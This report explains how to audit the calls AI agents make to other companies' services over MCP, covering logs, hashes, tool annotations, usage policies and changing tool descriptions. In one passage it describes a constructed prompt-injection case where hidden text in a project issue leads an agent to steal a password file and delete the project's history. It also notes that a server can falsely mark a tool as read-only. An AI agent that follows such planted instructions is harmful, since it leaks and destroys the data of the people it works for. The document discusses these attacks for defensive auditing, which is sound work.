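# Auditing the tools and APIs that AI agents call across vendors

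## What an audit of an agent's outside calls has to establish

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. It carries out many of them, such as looking up a price, booking a room or placing an order, by sending requests to services that other companies run. Auditing these outside calls means working out afterwards what the agent asked for, what the service had promised at that moment and what the service then did. This is hard because the evidence is spread across several companies, each of which recorded its own part for its own purposes, if it recorded anything.

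Programs have long called other companies' software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of operations that a service offers to outside programs, with fixed rules for requests and answers. Usually a programmer reads the documentation and writes the call into the code. An agent picks its calls while it works, so it needs a way to learn what a service offers as it goes. Stein, in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), calls the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, the dominant open protocol for this. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that presents a list of tools. Each tool is a single operation with a name, a set of inputs and a description. The language model uses the description to decide whether to call the tool and what to send.

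Use of the protocol has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the MCP software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP software, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The figure for November 2025 was a little over 90 million. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated systems often download the same library again when they set up a new machine. Download counts also don't show how many calls were made.

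Counts of actual calls are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, but it doesn't give the January count. In the same post, Resend, a company that sends e-mail for other firms' software, reports over a million tool calls in a month, or roughly 33,000 a day. Part of the growth comes from single requests that trigger several calls. A user who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting may set off calls to a calendar, Slack, a mailbox and Google Drive, so auditing that one request can involve several companies.

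What the calls do matters even more to an auditor. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers and separated tools that only read or analyse from "action tools", which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers, and the count leaves out servers that agents reach over the network without downloading anything. A supplier's ordering system would normally be one of these, so the 65% is at best weak evidence about calls between companies.

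### One call from request to answer

The following example is invented. A chain of repair shops, the buyer, uses an agent to keep its branches stocked with spare parts. In one working day, the agent calls the create_order tool on a parts supplier's MCP server 1,000 times. For each order, the supplier's server calls a payment company, which charges the buyer's account.

Take the call of 10:04. The purchasing manager has told the agent to keep every branch supplied and to spend no more than €90 on any one order. The agent's host, the application in which the language model runs, has fetched the supplier's list of tools, and the descriptions on it have become part of the text from which the model works. Branch 12 is short of brake discs. The model picks create_order and fills in a part number, a quantity and a delivery address, and the host sends these to the supplier's server along with a credential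 that identifies the buyer. The server checks the credential, enters the order in the supplier's database and asks the payment company for €84. Once the payment company has approved the charge, the server sends its answer back. In simplified form, and on the pattern of a sample answer in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the answer looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": 417,
  "result": {
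    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Order 88120 created" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host passes the text to the model, which moves on to the next branch, and the buyer's log records "10:04, create_order, success".

A single call can involve more than one request. Under the same specification, a server may reply that it needs more input, and the host then sends the request again with the missing information. The buyer's 1,000 calls could therefore leave more than 1,000 requests in the supplier's log even if nothing went wrong. The supplier's log of one day's orders may also be spread across a dozen machines, because MCP has been stateless since July 2026. Each request contains everything a server needs to handle it, so any available machine can take the next one, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

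### The parties and what each can see

| Party | In the example | Sees directly | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The buyer | Its own instructions, the bills, the parts that arrive | The messages between agent and server, unless the operator shows them |
| Operator: whoever runs the agent and its infrastructure | Also the buyer | Every request that leaves the agent and every answer that comes back | What happens inside the supplier's systems |
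| Provider: the company that runs the service | The supplier | Requests as they arrive, its own database, its own call to the payment company | The manager's instruction and the €90 limit |
| The provider's own supplier | The payment company | The request for a charge, and the account | Which parts the money paid for, and probably that an agent was involved |
| Auditor: whoever checks the records afterwards | An outside accountant | What the others hand over | Everything else |

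The buyer in the example both owns and operates its agent. A firm that rents an agent from a software company is in a weaker position, because it depends on that company even for the record of what the agent did.

An agent's operator and the provider of the service it calls can each record the call. The operator's entry, the action record, should state who called what, for whom, with what authority and when. The provider's entry, the service record, is useful in its own right because the provider can record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported sending. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the standards body IETF, builds on this difference between the records so that an auditor need not trust the agent.

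The payment company's records are harder for the buyer to get. The buyer's bank statement will show a charge, perhaps one sum for the whole day, but the buyer takes no part in the exchange between the supplier and the payment company, and it may have no agreement that lets it ask the payment company for records. If the supplier's server sent the request for the €84 twice by mistake, those records hold the best evidence of it.

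### The four questions

For each of the 1,000 calls an audit has to settle four questions:

1. **What did the agent call?** A full answer gives the tool, the inputs and the time, and also the owner for whom the agent acted and the authority it had. For the call of 10:04 that includes the manager's instruction.
2. **Under which contract?** The contract in force consists of the service description (the machine-readable statement of what the service offers, how to call it and what it returns) and the terms of use, both as they stood at the moment of the call. Suppose that at noon the supplier replaces "buyers may cancel within an hour" with "all orders are final". The morning's orders and the afternoon's then fall under different promises, although the calls look identical.
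3. **What did the service do?** The supplier may have created one order, two or none, and the charge may or may not match the price.
4. **Whose word supports each answer?** In a dispute with the supplier, an unsigned entry from the supplier's own database carries little weight. The same fact from the payment company, which has less to gain from either version, carries more.

An auditor can use a service description to establish what the supplier promised, but not whether the supplier's software did it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a host should treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

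### What "create_order, success" leaves open

The buyer's log line gives a tool name and a time. It lacks the inputs, so an auditor cannot tell an order for two brake discs from an order for two hundred. It also lacks any link to the manager's instruction, so nobody can check whether the agent stayed within its limit. Kuehlewind and Birkholz make the same complaint about financial systems, whose logs typically hold entries such as "payment executed" with no link to an approval.

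An auditor may have trouble finding the approval. MCP's rules require the host to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool. But an agent that makes 1,000 calls in an eight-hour day makes one every 29 seconds, and no purchasing manager will confirm each of them by hand. The buyer will instead rely on a standing approval given once, perhaps months earlier, and the auditor needs its wording and date.

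Adding the inputs would still not explain why the agent placed the order. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a developer asks an agent to summarise the open issues of a software project. The agent follows hidden instructions in one issue, reads a file of passwords, sends the contents to an outside address and deletes the project's history. Because the agent has the developer's permissions, every step is an ordinary local action, and the logs contain only a sequence of tool calls that look legitimate. The same could happen at the repair shops if hidden text in a parts catalogue led the agent to order two hundred discs. The log line would be accurate but no different from the line for any other order.

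The line contains nothing about the contract in force. Its only record of what the service did is the word "success", which an auditor can easily misread. The buyer's software wrote that word because the supplier's server returned an answer with the field "isError" set to false. The buyer has no independent knowledge that an order exists, so an auditor who finds that the buyer's log agrees with the supplier's has still relied only on the supplier's claim. Depending on how the operator wrote its logging code, "success" may mean even less, for instance that some answer came back before the time limit ran out.

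### Hashes, signatures, append-only logs and trace identifiers

A handful of older techniques can make such records stronger. None of them is specific to agents.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed, public procedure computes from a piece of data. The widely used procedure SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the buyer stores the hash of the create_order description at 10:04, it can check months later whether a text from the supplier is that description or an edited one.

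A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a secret key. If a supplier signs the statement "order 88120 accepted, €84" with a key that only it has, anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. This makes it hard for the supplier to deny having made the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

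An append-only log accepts new entries and makes any change to old ones detectable. A common design includes in each entry the hash of the one before it, so editing entry 417 breaks its link with entry 418. Whoever controls the whole log could recompute every entry from 417 onwards, so the edit is only detectable if an outsider holds a copy of a later hash. A transparency log is a public register built on this principle. The hashes don't reveal calls that were never logged. If the buyer's software fails to log the 600th of 1,000 calls, the other 999 entries still link correctly. An audit therefore needs separate evidence of completeness, the property that no record is missing.

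A trace identifier is a value passed along with a call so that different companies' records of one task can be joined. For example, the buyer's agent attaches "trace-0417" to its call, the supplier's server stores the value and attaches it to its own request to the payment company, and an auditor can later match the three records. The ID that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already puts on every request cannot be used to join these records, because the specification only requires it to differ from the IDs of the same sender's requests that still await an answer. The sender may reuse the number 417 the same afternoon, another of the supplier's customers may be using it at the same moment, and the supplier's request to the payment company will have a different ID.

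## What a machine-readable description can say about a service

An auditor who wants to know what the supplier promised at 10:04 starts with the service description, which can describe the service's syntax, meaning and terms. Syntax covers the names of operations and the names and types of their inputs and outputs. Meaning covers what an operation does and what it acts on. Terms cover what the buyer may do with the service, how long the supplier keeps the data, who it shares the data with, and who pays when something goes wrong. Current formats describe syntax well, but they describe meaning only in part and terms hardly at all.

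| Layer | What the supplier could state about create_order | What can happen if the statement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `quantity` is a whole number of at least 1 | The agent sends "two" and the server rejects the request |
| Meaning | The call places a binding order and charges the account. `quantity` counts axle sets of two discs each | Branch 12 wants two discs and receives four |
| Terms | The buyer may cancel within an hour. The supplier gives the delivery address to its carrier and deletes it after two years. It refunds duplicate orders | The parties argue over who pays for the surplus discs |

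A server usually rejects a request with a syntax error at once, but a mistake about meaning can go unnoticed until the parcel arrives, because a quantity of 2 is valid whether it counts discs or sets. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compare this with a customer who asks for a flight to Springfield and a travel agent who asks which Springfield. They reviewed 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and parsing messages but little for this kind of clarification. MCP lets a server request more input during a call, but the supplier's server will send the question "discs or sets?" only if its programmers foresaw the confusion.

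### From WSDL to OpenAPI

Programmers tried to solve this problem long before language models. The Web Services Description Language (WSDL), which IBM, Microsoft and Ariba proposed in 2001, dealt with syntax. A WSDL file lists a service's operations, the messages each one accepts and returns, the type of every field, and the address and message format for calling it. Software can turn the file into working code that calls the service, but the file has no formal way to state what an operation does. Suppose the supplier also offers get_quote, which takes a part number and a quantity and returns a price. If create_order took the same inputs and returned the price charged, the two entries would differ only in their names, although calling get_quote is free and calling create_order costs €84.

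Semantic Annotations for WSDL (SAWSDL), a 2007 standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets the author of a WSDL file attach references to shared concepts. The concepts come from an ontology, a published vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can process. In simplified form, the supplier's entry for `quantity` might look like this:

```xml
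<element name="quantity" type="integer"
         sawsdl:modelReference="parts:NumberOfAxleSets"/>
```

If another supplier's field `qty` pointed to the same concept, the buyer's software could determine that both quantities are in axle sets. SAWSDL supplies only the pointer, so somebody in the parts trade still has to write the ontology, and competing suppliers have to adopt it.

OWL-S, a more ambitious design that researchers submitted to the W3C in 2004, provides an ontology for services themselves. It describes an operation by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For create_order, in plain notation rather than OWL-S's own:

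```text
inputs:        part number p, quantity q, address a
output:        order number n
precondition:  the buyer's account is open and q sets of p are in stock
effect:        exactly one new order n exists, for q sets of p,
               and the buyer's account falls by the price of q sets
```

Inputs and outputs are data that pass between programs. Preconditions and effects describe the state of the world before and after the call. A planning program can use them to chain services by finding one whose effect satisfies the precondition of the next. An auditor would value the effect most. If the supplier had published the effect above, an auditor could check whether 1,000 successful calls had added 1,000 orders to its database and lowered the account balance by the sum of their prices.

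OWL-S saw little use outside research. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, the cost of maintaining ontologies and a poor fit with the web APIs that companies were building. To write the effect in the example, the supplier needs agreed definitions of an order, an account, a price and a set in stock, and someone has to revise them whenever the sales department introduces a new kind of discount.

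Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, also blame the difficulty of agreeing on large ontologies and the cost of annotation. They add that programs of the time couldn't reason well enough to do much with the annotations, so there were no valuable applications to justify the effort. By their count, work on semantic web services peaked in 2008 at 142.5 per 100,000 computer science publications, though this measures what researchers wrote about and is little evidence of what companies ran. The explanations are plausible historical judgements, but they don't come from a test.

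OpenAPI, a format for describing web APIs that grew out of the Swagger project of the early 2010s, kept the part of WSDL that programmers used. An OpenAPI file lists operations, parameters, data types, possible responses and the kind of credential a caller needs, and software can generate code and tests from it. The format doesn't require a link to an ontology and has no fields for preconditions or effects, so the file's author explains what an operation means in free text. The HTTP method gives some information about effects. By convention, a GET request only reads, and repeating a PUT or DELETE has the same intended effect as sending it once. Neither convention covers POST, which create_order would normally use. An optional field can link to a web page with the terms of service.

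Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, present WSDL and OpenAPI as formal contracts and criticize agents for advertising their abilities in unverified, non-binding natural language. The contrast is fair for agents that describe themselves to other agents in prose, but less fair to MCP tools, which also have formal rules for their inputs. OpenAPI relies on the same kind of prose to explain what an operation does.

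### An MCP tool definition, field by field

The supplier's server might return this definition when the buyer's host asks for its list of tools:

```json
{
  "name": "create_order",
  "title": "Order spare parts",
  "description": "Places an order and charges the account on file. Quantity is in axle sets of two. Buyers may cancel within an hour.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
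      "part_number": { "type": "string" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "delivery_address": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["part_number", "quantity", "delivery_address"]
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification defines these fields and several optional ones:

- `name` identifies the tool within its server. Two suppliers may each offer a create_order, and the specification warns against telling servers apart by the names they give themselves, because nothing guarantees that those are unique. The buyer's action record therefore needs the server's address too.
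- `title` and `icons` are for display to people.
- `description` is free text. In this definition it is the only place where the supplier mentions the charge, the unit of quantity and the right to cancel.
- `inputSchema` sets out the permitted inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. The supplier can also mark an input so that its value travels in the header of the HTTP request. A relay on the way can then read the value without opening the body, which is why the specification tells suppliers not to mark passwords or personal data.
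- `outputSchema`, which is optional, does the same for the answer. If a supplier provides one, its server must return data that fit it, and the client, the part of the host that talks to the server, should check them.
- `annotations` holds optional hints about the tool's behaviour.

The supplier in the example left out `outputSchema`, so its server could answer with just "Order 88120 created". If the schema had required an `amount_charged` field, the buyer would have had the supplier's figure for each order and could have compared the total with its bank statement. But a schema constrains only the form of an answer, so a server that charges €168 and reports €84 still returns a valid number.

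Since its July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol has allowed suppliers to use every keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12 in their schemas (*Key Changes*, 2026). A supplier could use one of these keywords to require a telephone number only for express deliveries. Software can then check a rule that was previously written in prose, but the rule still applies only to the inputs and doesn't describe what the order does.

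A tool definition has no separate field for terms, so a supplier has to state them in prose. If a server keeps something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the specification advises the supplier to state in the tool's description when it expires, for instance after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model can take this into account. The advice doesn't cover how long the supplier keeps the delivery address afterwards, which the supplier can also state only in prose.

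### The four hints

The hints are semantic annotations, which are machine-readable labels for meaning or effect. The Model Context Protocol project introduced them in March 2025 and reviewed them in a blog post a year later. Each hint is a yes-or-no value with a default that applies when the supplier leaves it out.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Default | Accurate value for create_order |
|---|---|---|---|
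| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may destroy something, as opposed to only adding something | true | false, since the call adds an order |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a repeat of the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | false, since a repeat creates a second order |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or sources beyond a closed domain | true | Debatable: the order database is closed, but the server also calls a payment company |

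A client that follows the worst-case defaults treats a tool without hints as one that may change or destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties. According to the post, many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A client can use `readOnlyHint` to skip a confirmation, `destructiveHint` to show a warning, `idempotentHint` to retry after a failure, and `openWorldHint` to treat a tool's output with more suspicion. None of these four hints indicates whether a tool spends money. A supplier can truthfully mark `create_order` as non-destructive, and a client that warns only before destructive calls will let the agent spend €84 without a warning.

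A wrong `idempotentHint` can lead to an expensive duplicate order. Suppose the connection breaks just after the supplier creates order 88120 but before the response arrives. Under the July 2026 rules, the response is lost and the client has to issue the request again under a new request ID. If `create_order` isn't idempotent, Branch 12 now has two orders, and the different request IDs make them look like two separate decisions. A careful host would ask someone before retrying, but it has no reason to if the hint wrongly marks the tool as idempotent.

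### Why clients should distrust hints

A Model Context Protocol server can offer a tool marked read-only that deletes the user's files, because the protocol doesn't compare this hint with what the tool's code does. The specification's rule against relying on tool descriptions from untrusted servers therefore covers hints too. Clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers, according to *ToolAnnotationsSchema* in the protocol's official TypeScript library.

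Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two inventors, asked at the start how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title. The designers compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients distrust by default, and they let each client decide how much weight to give it.

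The objection is strongest for `readOnlyHint`, because its main use is to let a client skip a confirmation, and no client should do that on the word of an unknown supplier. But because the defaults are pessimistic, a dishonest supplier gains only by making a dangerous tool look harmless. A client can therefore believe a supplier that labels its own tool destructive, with little risk beyond perhaps an unnecessary warning.

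The compromise does not define what makes a server trusted. The project's post reports that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. By that standard, the buyer trusted the supplier's hints as soon as it connected to the server, whether or not anyone there had considered the question. An auditor who finds that no one confirmed an order should therefore check which hints the host had received and what rule it used to accept them.

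Even an untrusted hint is worth saving for an audit, because the copy shows what the supplier claimed. A buyer shouldn't rely on the hint "idempotent" to prevent double orders, but if a repeated call leads to a second charge, the auditor can compare the supplier's claim with the bank record.

One tool's hints also can't describe a danger that comes from several tools together. The post uses programmer Simon Willison's example of the "lethal trifecta", which combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. In the case Chen and colleagues constructed, stealing the passwords required all three. Tools from three different suppliers could together allow such a theft even if each tool's description were accurate.

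### Proposals for more annotations

Developers have proposed a richer vocabulary, but none of their proposals has become part of the protocol so far. The March 2026 post listed five. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in their own production systems. Another would add a comprehensive list of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and the other three would each add a single hint, for secrets, unsafe output and trust.

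The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an interest group in April 2026, listed four draft proposals under discussion. The trust and comprehensive proposals were still among them, along with one for checks before a call and one for stating which models suit a tool. The group, which can only make recommendations, was also considering whether annotations should be able to change from call to call, and whether tool answers, as well as tool definitions, should include them.

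The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol is still the newest, and its list of changes contains nothing about the hints. In November 2026, the project announced a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next release. Its regular timetable requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January.

The maintainers have reasons to go slowly. One of the maintainers, Jonathan Hefner, asked about an early draft how a client would behave differently if it saw the new annotations, and the project now asks this about every proposal. That test is sensible for software that must decide whether to show a warning. An auditor might choose a different test, because a label stating that a quantity counts axle sets may let the auditor settle a dispute over four discs even if it changes nothing on the screen.

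A supplier could publish its unit of quantity now, without waiting for the protocol to define a field for it, because a tool definition can carry extra fields in a part called `_meta`, under names that include the owner's domain. Ordinary clients would ignore a field they don't support, so the buyer's programmers would have to add support for it.

### What MCP, A2A and ACP cannot express

The gaps are wider when agents have to act under shared rules. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five protocols, including MCP, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which they use to negotiate. They looked for six things that a group of agents would need to make collective decisions: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a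 human, and an audit log that shows tampering and allows a replay of the decision. They counted only what each specification contains, not features a company could build on top.

MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, and ACP scored 2. None of the three provides a way to vote, record dissent or escalate a decision to a human. MCP scored for partial support of audit, A2A for partial support of membership, and ACP for partial support of membership and debate.

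Most of this matters little to a shop that orders brake discs, which has no need for voting, but escalation and audit do matter. The purchasing manager might want to approve every order above €90. According to the study, MCP's ability to ask a user for input mid-call doesn't amount to escalation, because the protocol has no standard way to state when a decision must go to a person and to whom. The buyer has to build that rule into its own software, and the supplier's server will have no information about it.

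Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP a point for audit because the November 2025 version had structured answers to tool calls and sessions that keep track of a connection, though they noted that it had no tamper-evident log. That point has also become harder to defend, since the July 2026 release removed sessions.

The study doesn't cover terms of use. Kadaboina (2026) observes in *Anumati* that MCP and A2A control who may call an operation but not under what conditions. Neither protocol defines a versioned usage policy, a record that the caller accepted it, or a way to block calls until the caller has dealt with a new version.

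### Anumati: a usage policy with a hash and a record of acceptance

Kadaboina, an independent researcher, built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each human user had accepted. Users spent a median of less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records showed that people had clicked, but not whether they had read or followed the terms. With Anumati, he tries to get more evidence from agents, which can read every clause, by adding three kinds of record.

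The provider publishes a policy document. It contains a version number, a date from which it applies and a list of claims, each of which expresses one clause as a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. A claim for the supplier's cancellation rule might look like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "id": "claim-cancel-1h",
  "clause_ref": "4.2",
  "rule_type": "permission",
  "action": "cancel",
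  "asset": "order",
  "constraint": "within 60 minutes",
  "since_version": "2.1.0"
}
```

The document also includes its own SHA-256 hash. Inserting the hash changes the text, so the provider computes it with the hash field empty and then fills in the result. If the meaning of a clause changes, the claim needs a new `id` so that software can identify exactly what changed between versions.

Before its first call, the agent returns a consent record that identifies the policy by its hash. For each claim in the policy, the record must state whether the agent understood the claim and whether the agent disputes it. If the agent disputes some claims, the provider blocks only the tools those claims apply to. Each record points to the previous one, so the history of acceptance forms a chain.

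The agent writes the third record, which Kadaboina calls an adherence event, for every action. The agent states which clause it considered, whether it decided to permit, deny or escalate, and why, in ordinary language. If the buyer's agent used Anumati, its 1,000 orders would produce at least 1,000 of these records.

The policy hash in the consent record would let the buyer show which set of claims its agent had accepted before the 10:04 order, even if the supplier had since taken the page down. This is an improvement over a link to a web page. But the hash covers only the machine-readable document, which links to the human-readable terms at a separate address and does not include their text. The supplier could edit those terms without changing the hash, and would probably rely on them in a dispute. A second hash, of the human-readable terms, would close this gap.

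The adherence events are weaker evidence than the consent records. Kadaboina writes that they prove compliance as well as agreement, but his own account of the limits contradicts this. Because the agent reports on itself, it can record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it, and the provider has no independent check. He argues that a false entry at least makes bad faith easier to establish than no entry would. That is reasonable, but it makes the entry useful as an admission, not as proof of what the agent did. The events also cover only the buyer's conduct, so an auditor could not use them to check whether the supplier had honoured a cancellation.

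The practical evidence so far is a demonstration with two agents, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The provider's policy had three prohibitions, one of them against combining customer data for behavioural profiling. The calling agent refused a request for that purpose and went ahead with a statistical analysis that the policy allowed. Neither agent tried to cheat. Checking a trail of 1,000 events took about a quarter of a millisecond on a laptop. That time excludes network delays, and the software didn't yet check signatures.

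The MCP version also needs revision. It announces the policy in the opening handshake between client and server, which MCP abolished in July 2026. The natural replacement is the new discovery request, which lets a client query a server's capabilities. But clients don't have to send one, so an agent could place an order without seeing that a policy exists. To prevent this, the supplier would have to refuse calls from any agent that hadn't sent a consent record.

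### Formal vocabularies or plain language

The first argument for formal vocabularies is that they make audits repeatable. If the supplier states in an agreed notation that one call creates exactly one order and that `quantity` counts axle sets, a program can apply both statements to all 1,000 calls, and a second auditor who runs the same program will get the same result. Prose descriptions don't guarantee this. Kadaboina warns that his agent, which used a language model to interpret the policy, could produce different consent records from the same document on two runs, and he recommends a deterministic method for serious use. Yuan and colleagues add that when a protocol leaves meaning open, each company has to settle it separately in prompts and custom code, and few people notice this extra work.

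Companies didn't widely adopt the formal approach, despite years of research and a W3C standard. Petrova and colleagues argue that language models have removed much of the need for it, because they can interpret ordinary, unannotated text. A supplier can write "sold in sets of two, except for motorcycle parts" in a few seconds, but expressing the exception in an ontology would require an agreed concept of a motorcycle part. The buyer's model also received that sentence as input when it chose the quantity, so an auditor who wants to know why the agent ordered two sets has to read it, however good the formal labels are.

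A supplier can describe a service's effect falsely in OWL-S as easily as in English, although a program can find the contradiction more easily in the OWL-S version.

How formal a description must be depends largely on who reads it and how often. A model that places one order can usually work from a clear sentence, and it can ask if it is unsure. An auditor has to apply the same statement to every call of the day, perhaps two years later and with a different model. A small formal vocabulary would serve that purpose by covering the unit of quantity, the currency, whether a call spends money, whether it is safe to repeat, and until when the buyer can cancel. Suppliers could agree on those items far more easily than on a full ontology of the parts trade. The exceptions can stay in prose, as long as the buyer keeps the exact wording its agent received.

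## Fixing which description was in force when the call was made

An MCP server returns its current list of tools, and the protocol has no way to request an earlier version. If the supplier rewrites the description of create_order at noon, an auditor who asks for it in the evening gets the new text. The buyer therefore has to save the description while its agent is working and record which saved text belongs to which call.

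An auditor who comes later may not find the server at all. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026, at three-day intervals. Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code repositories and MCP directories. Padilla then sent each candidate the handshake that older versions of MCP used to open a connection, and counted those that gave a valid answer as confirmed servers. On 21 July, 464 servers passed. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers.

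That figure comes from a single pair of scans and includes servers that were only briefly offline, such as the restarting servers and disconnected developers' laptops that Padilla mentions. An established supplier's ordering system should last longer, but a dispute can come up years after the order.

Servers that a buyer installs on its own machines can be hard to get running again too. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 such packages at random from the official registry, the public directory of MCP servers, and tried once to start each. Of these, 195 completed the handshake, 53 needed credentials that Afsar didn't supply, and 150 never started.

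### From the fetch to the call record

The buyer's client can save the evidence in six steps:

1. Fetch the complete list of tools, and note the server's address and the time the answer arrived.
2. Save the answer exactly as it came.
3. Put each tool definition into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the canonical text.
5. If the hash is new, store the canonical text under it.
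6. Write the hash into the record of every call that the agent makes from that description.

The last step takes little storage. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, so 1,000 calls add about 64 kilobytes to the day's log, and the buyer stores the description text only once per version.

The third step is necessary because the same JSON data can take many forms. These two texts mean the same:

```json
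{"name": "create_order", "inputSchema": {"type": "object"}}
```

```json
{"inputSchema": {"type": "object"}, "name": "create_order"}
```

In JSON, the order of the fields in an object has no meaning, but the two texts have different hashes. The supplier's server might switch from one to the other after a routine software update, and the buyer's log would then show a new contract where nothing had changed. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published method from 2020, prevents this by sorting the fields by name, removing the spaces between them and fixing one spelling for each number. Both texts become:

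```json
{"inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"create_order"}
```

The scheme doesn't reorder lists, because their order can matter. Servers return their tools as a list, and since July 2026 the Model Context Protocol has recommended, but not required, that they keep the same order every time. A hash of the whole list can therefore change even when no tool has. A buyer can avoid this by hashing each tool separately. It should also leave out the parts of the response that don't describe a tool, such as how long the client may reuse the list.

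Separate hashes also help with long lists, which a server may send in several pages. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other, according to *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that added rules for storing these lists. If the supplier changes its tools between the first page and the second, the client may see a tool twice or miss one, and the combined list may never have existed on the server.

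Converting a description to canonical form shouldn't alter its wording. Stripping punctuation to avoid false alarms turns "1.5 hours" into "15 hours" and may hide a real change. A false alarm does less harm, because an auditor can read the two saved texts and dismiss it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared stored descriptions with the current registry and found that 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms caused by whitespace.

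The hash also has to cover the whole definition. One of Padilla's tests fetches a server's tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, and compares each tool's name and a hash of its input schema. This would catch a new input but miss the supplier's change at noon from "Buyers may cancel within an hour" to "All orders are final", because that sentence is in the `description` field. If the supplier keeps its terms of use on a web page, the buyer should save and hash that page too, since a usage-policy hash like Kadaboina's doesn't cover it.

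### How often descriptions change

Bharti measured how long descriptions in the official registry stay current. The study reconstructs 120 states of the registry over the 89 days to 28 July 2026, during which the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Descriptions changed at least once for 8.6% of the 19,099 servers that appeared at any point. Counting changes to any part of an entry, including version details, the share was 24.8%.

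These changes are concentrated in a few servers. Among servers that Bharti could follow over at least ten intervals, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. An average rate is therefore misleading. If every entry had the same 1.47% chance of changing each day, the share that changed within 30 days would be 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. The share in Bharti's data is 11.9%, because the same few servers change repeatedly.

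An operator whose agent uses hundreds of servers can't rely on rechecking only those whose descriptions have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this approach by ranking servers by their past changes and rechecking the top 5%. It found only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed, and it couldn't find new servers, which made up roughly half of all servers whose descriptions changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and going through the whole catalogue at regular intervals. For the buyer, this means fetching the supplier's description regularly, even if it has never changed.

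The 8.6% is not the rate at which tool definitions change, because the registry holds a short description of each server, and the supplier can rewrite create_order on its own server without changing that entry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool definition in any of the registry's 72,606 version records in August 2026, so nobody can recover an old definition from the registry.

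Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 40.6% of them, a description or an address had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Kraishan calls such changes silent, but the count includes every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a typing error. More worrying for an auditor are the 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan writes that most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. The first step of the procedure therefore saves the server's address.

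### When to fetch

| When the client fetches | Cost for 1,000 calls | What the buyer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 1,000 extra requests | The text just before each call |
| Before every hundredth call, and once at the end | 11 requests | The text at 11 moments of the day |
| Once per session or task | One request for each | The text when the work began |
| On notice of a change | An open connection, plus one request per notice | The text after each notice that arrived |

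Fetching the description before every call need not add much overhead, because the client can compare hashes itself and pass the text to the model only if the hash has changed. The supplier could still change the text in the short gap between the fetch and the call.

Fetching once per session works only with versions of MCP from before July 2026, which still had sessions. Under the current version, the operator has to choose its own unit, such as a task or a working day. Older versions will remain in use for a while. In Afsar's sample, 192 of the 195 working servers connected using the June 2025 version, although that partly reflects the version Afsar's client requested.

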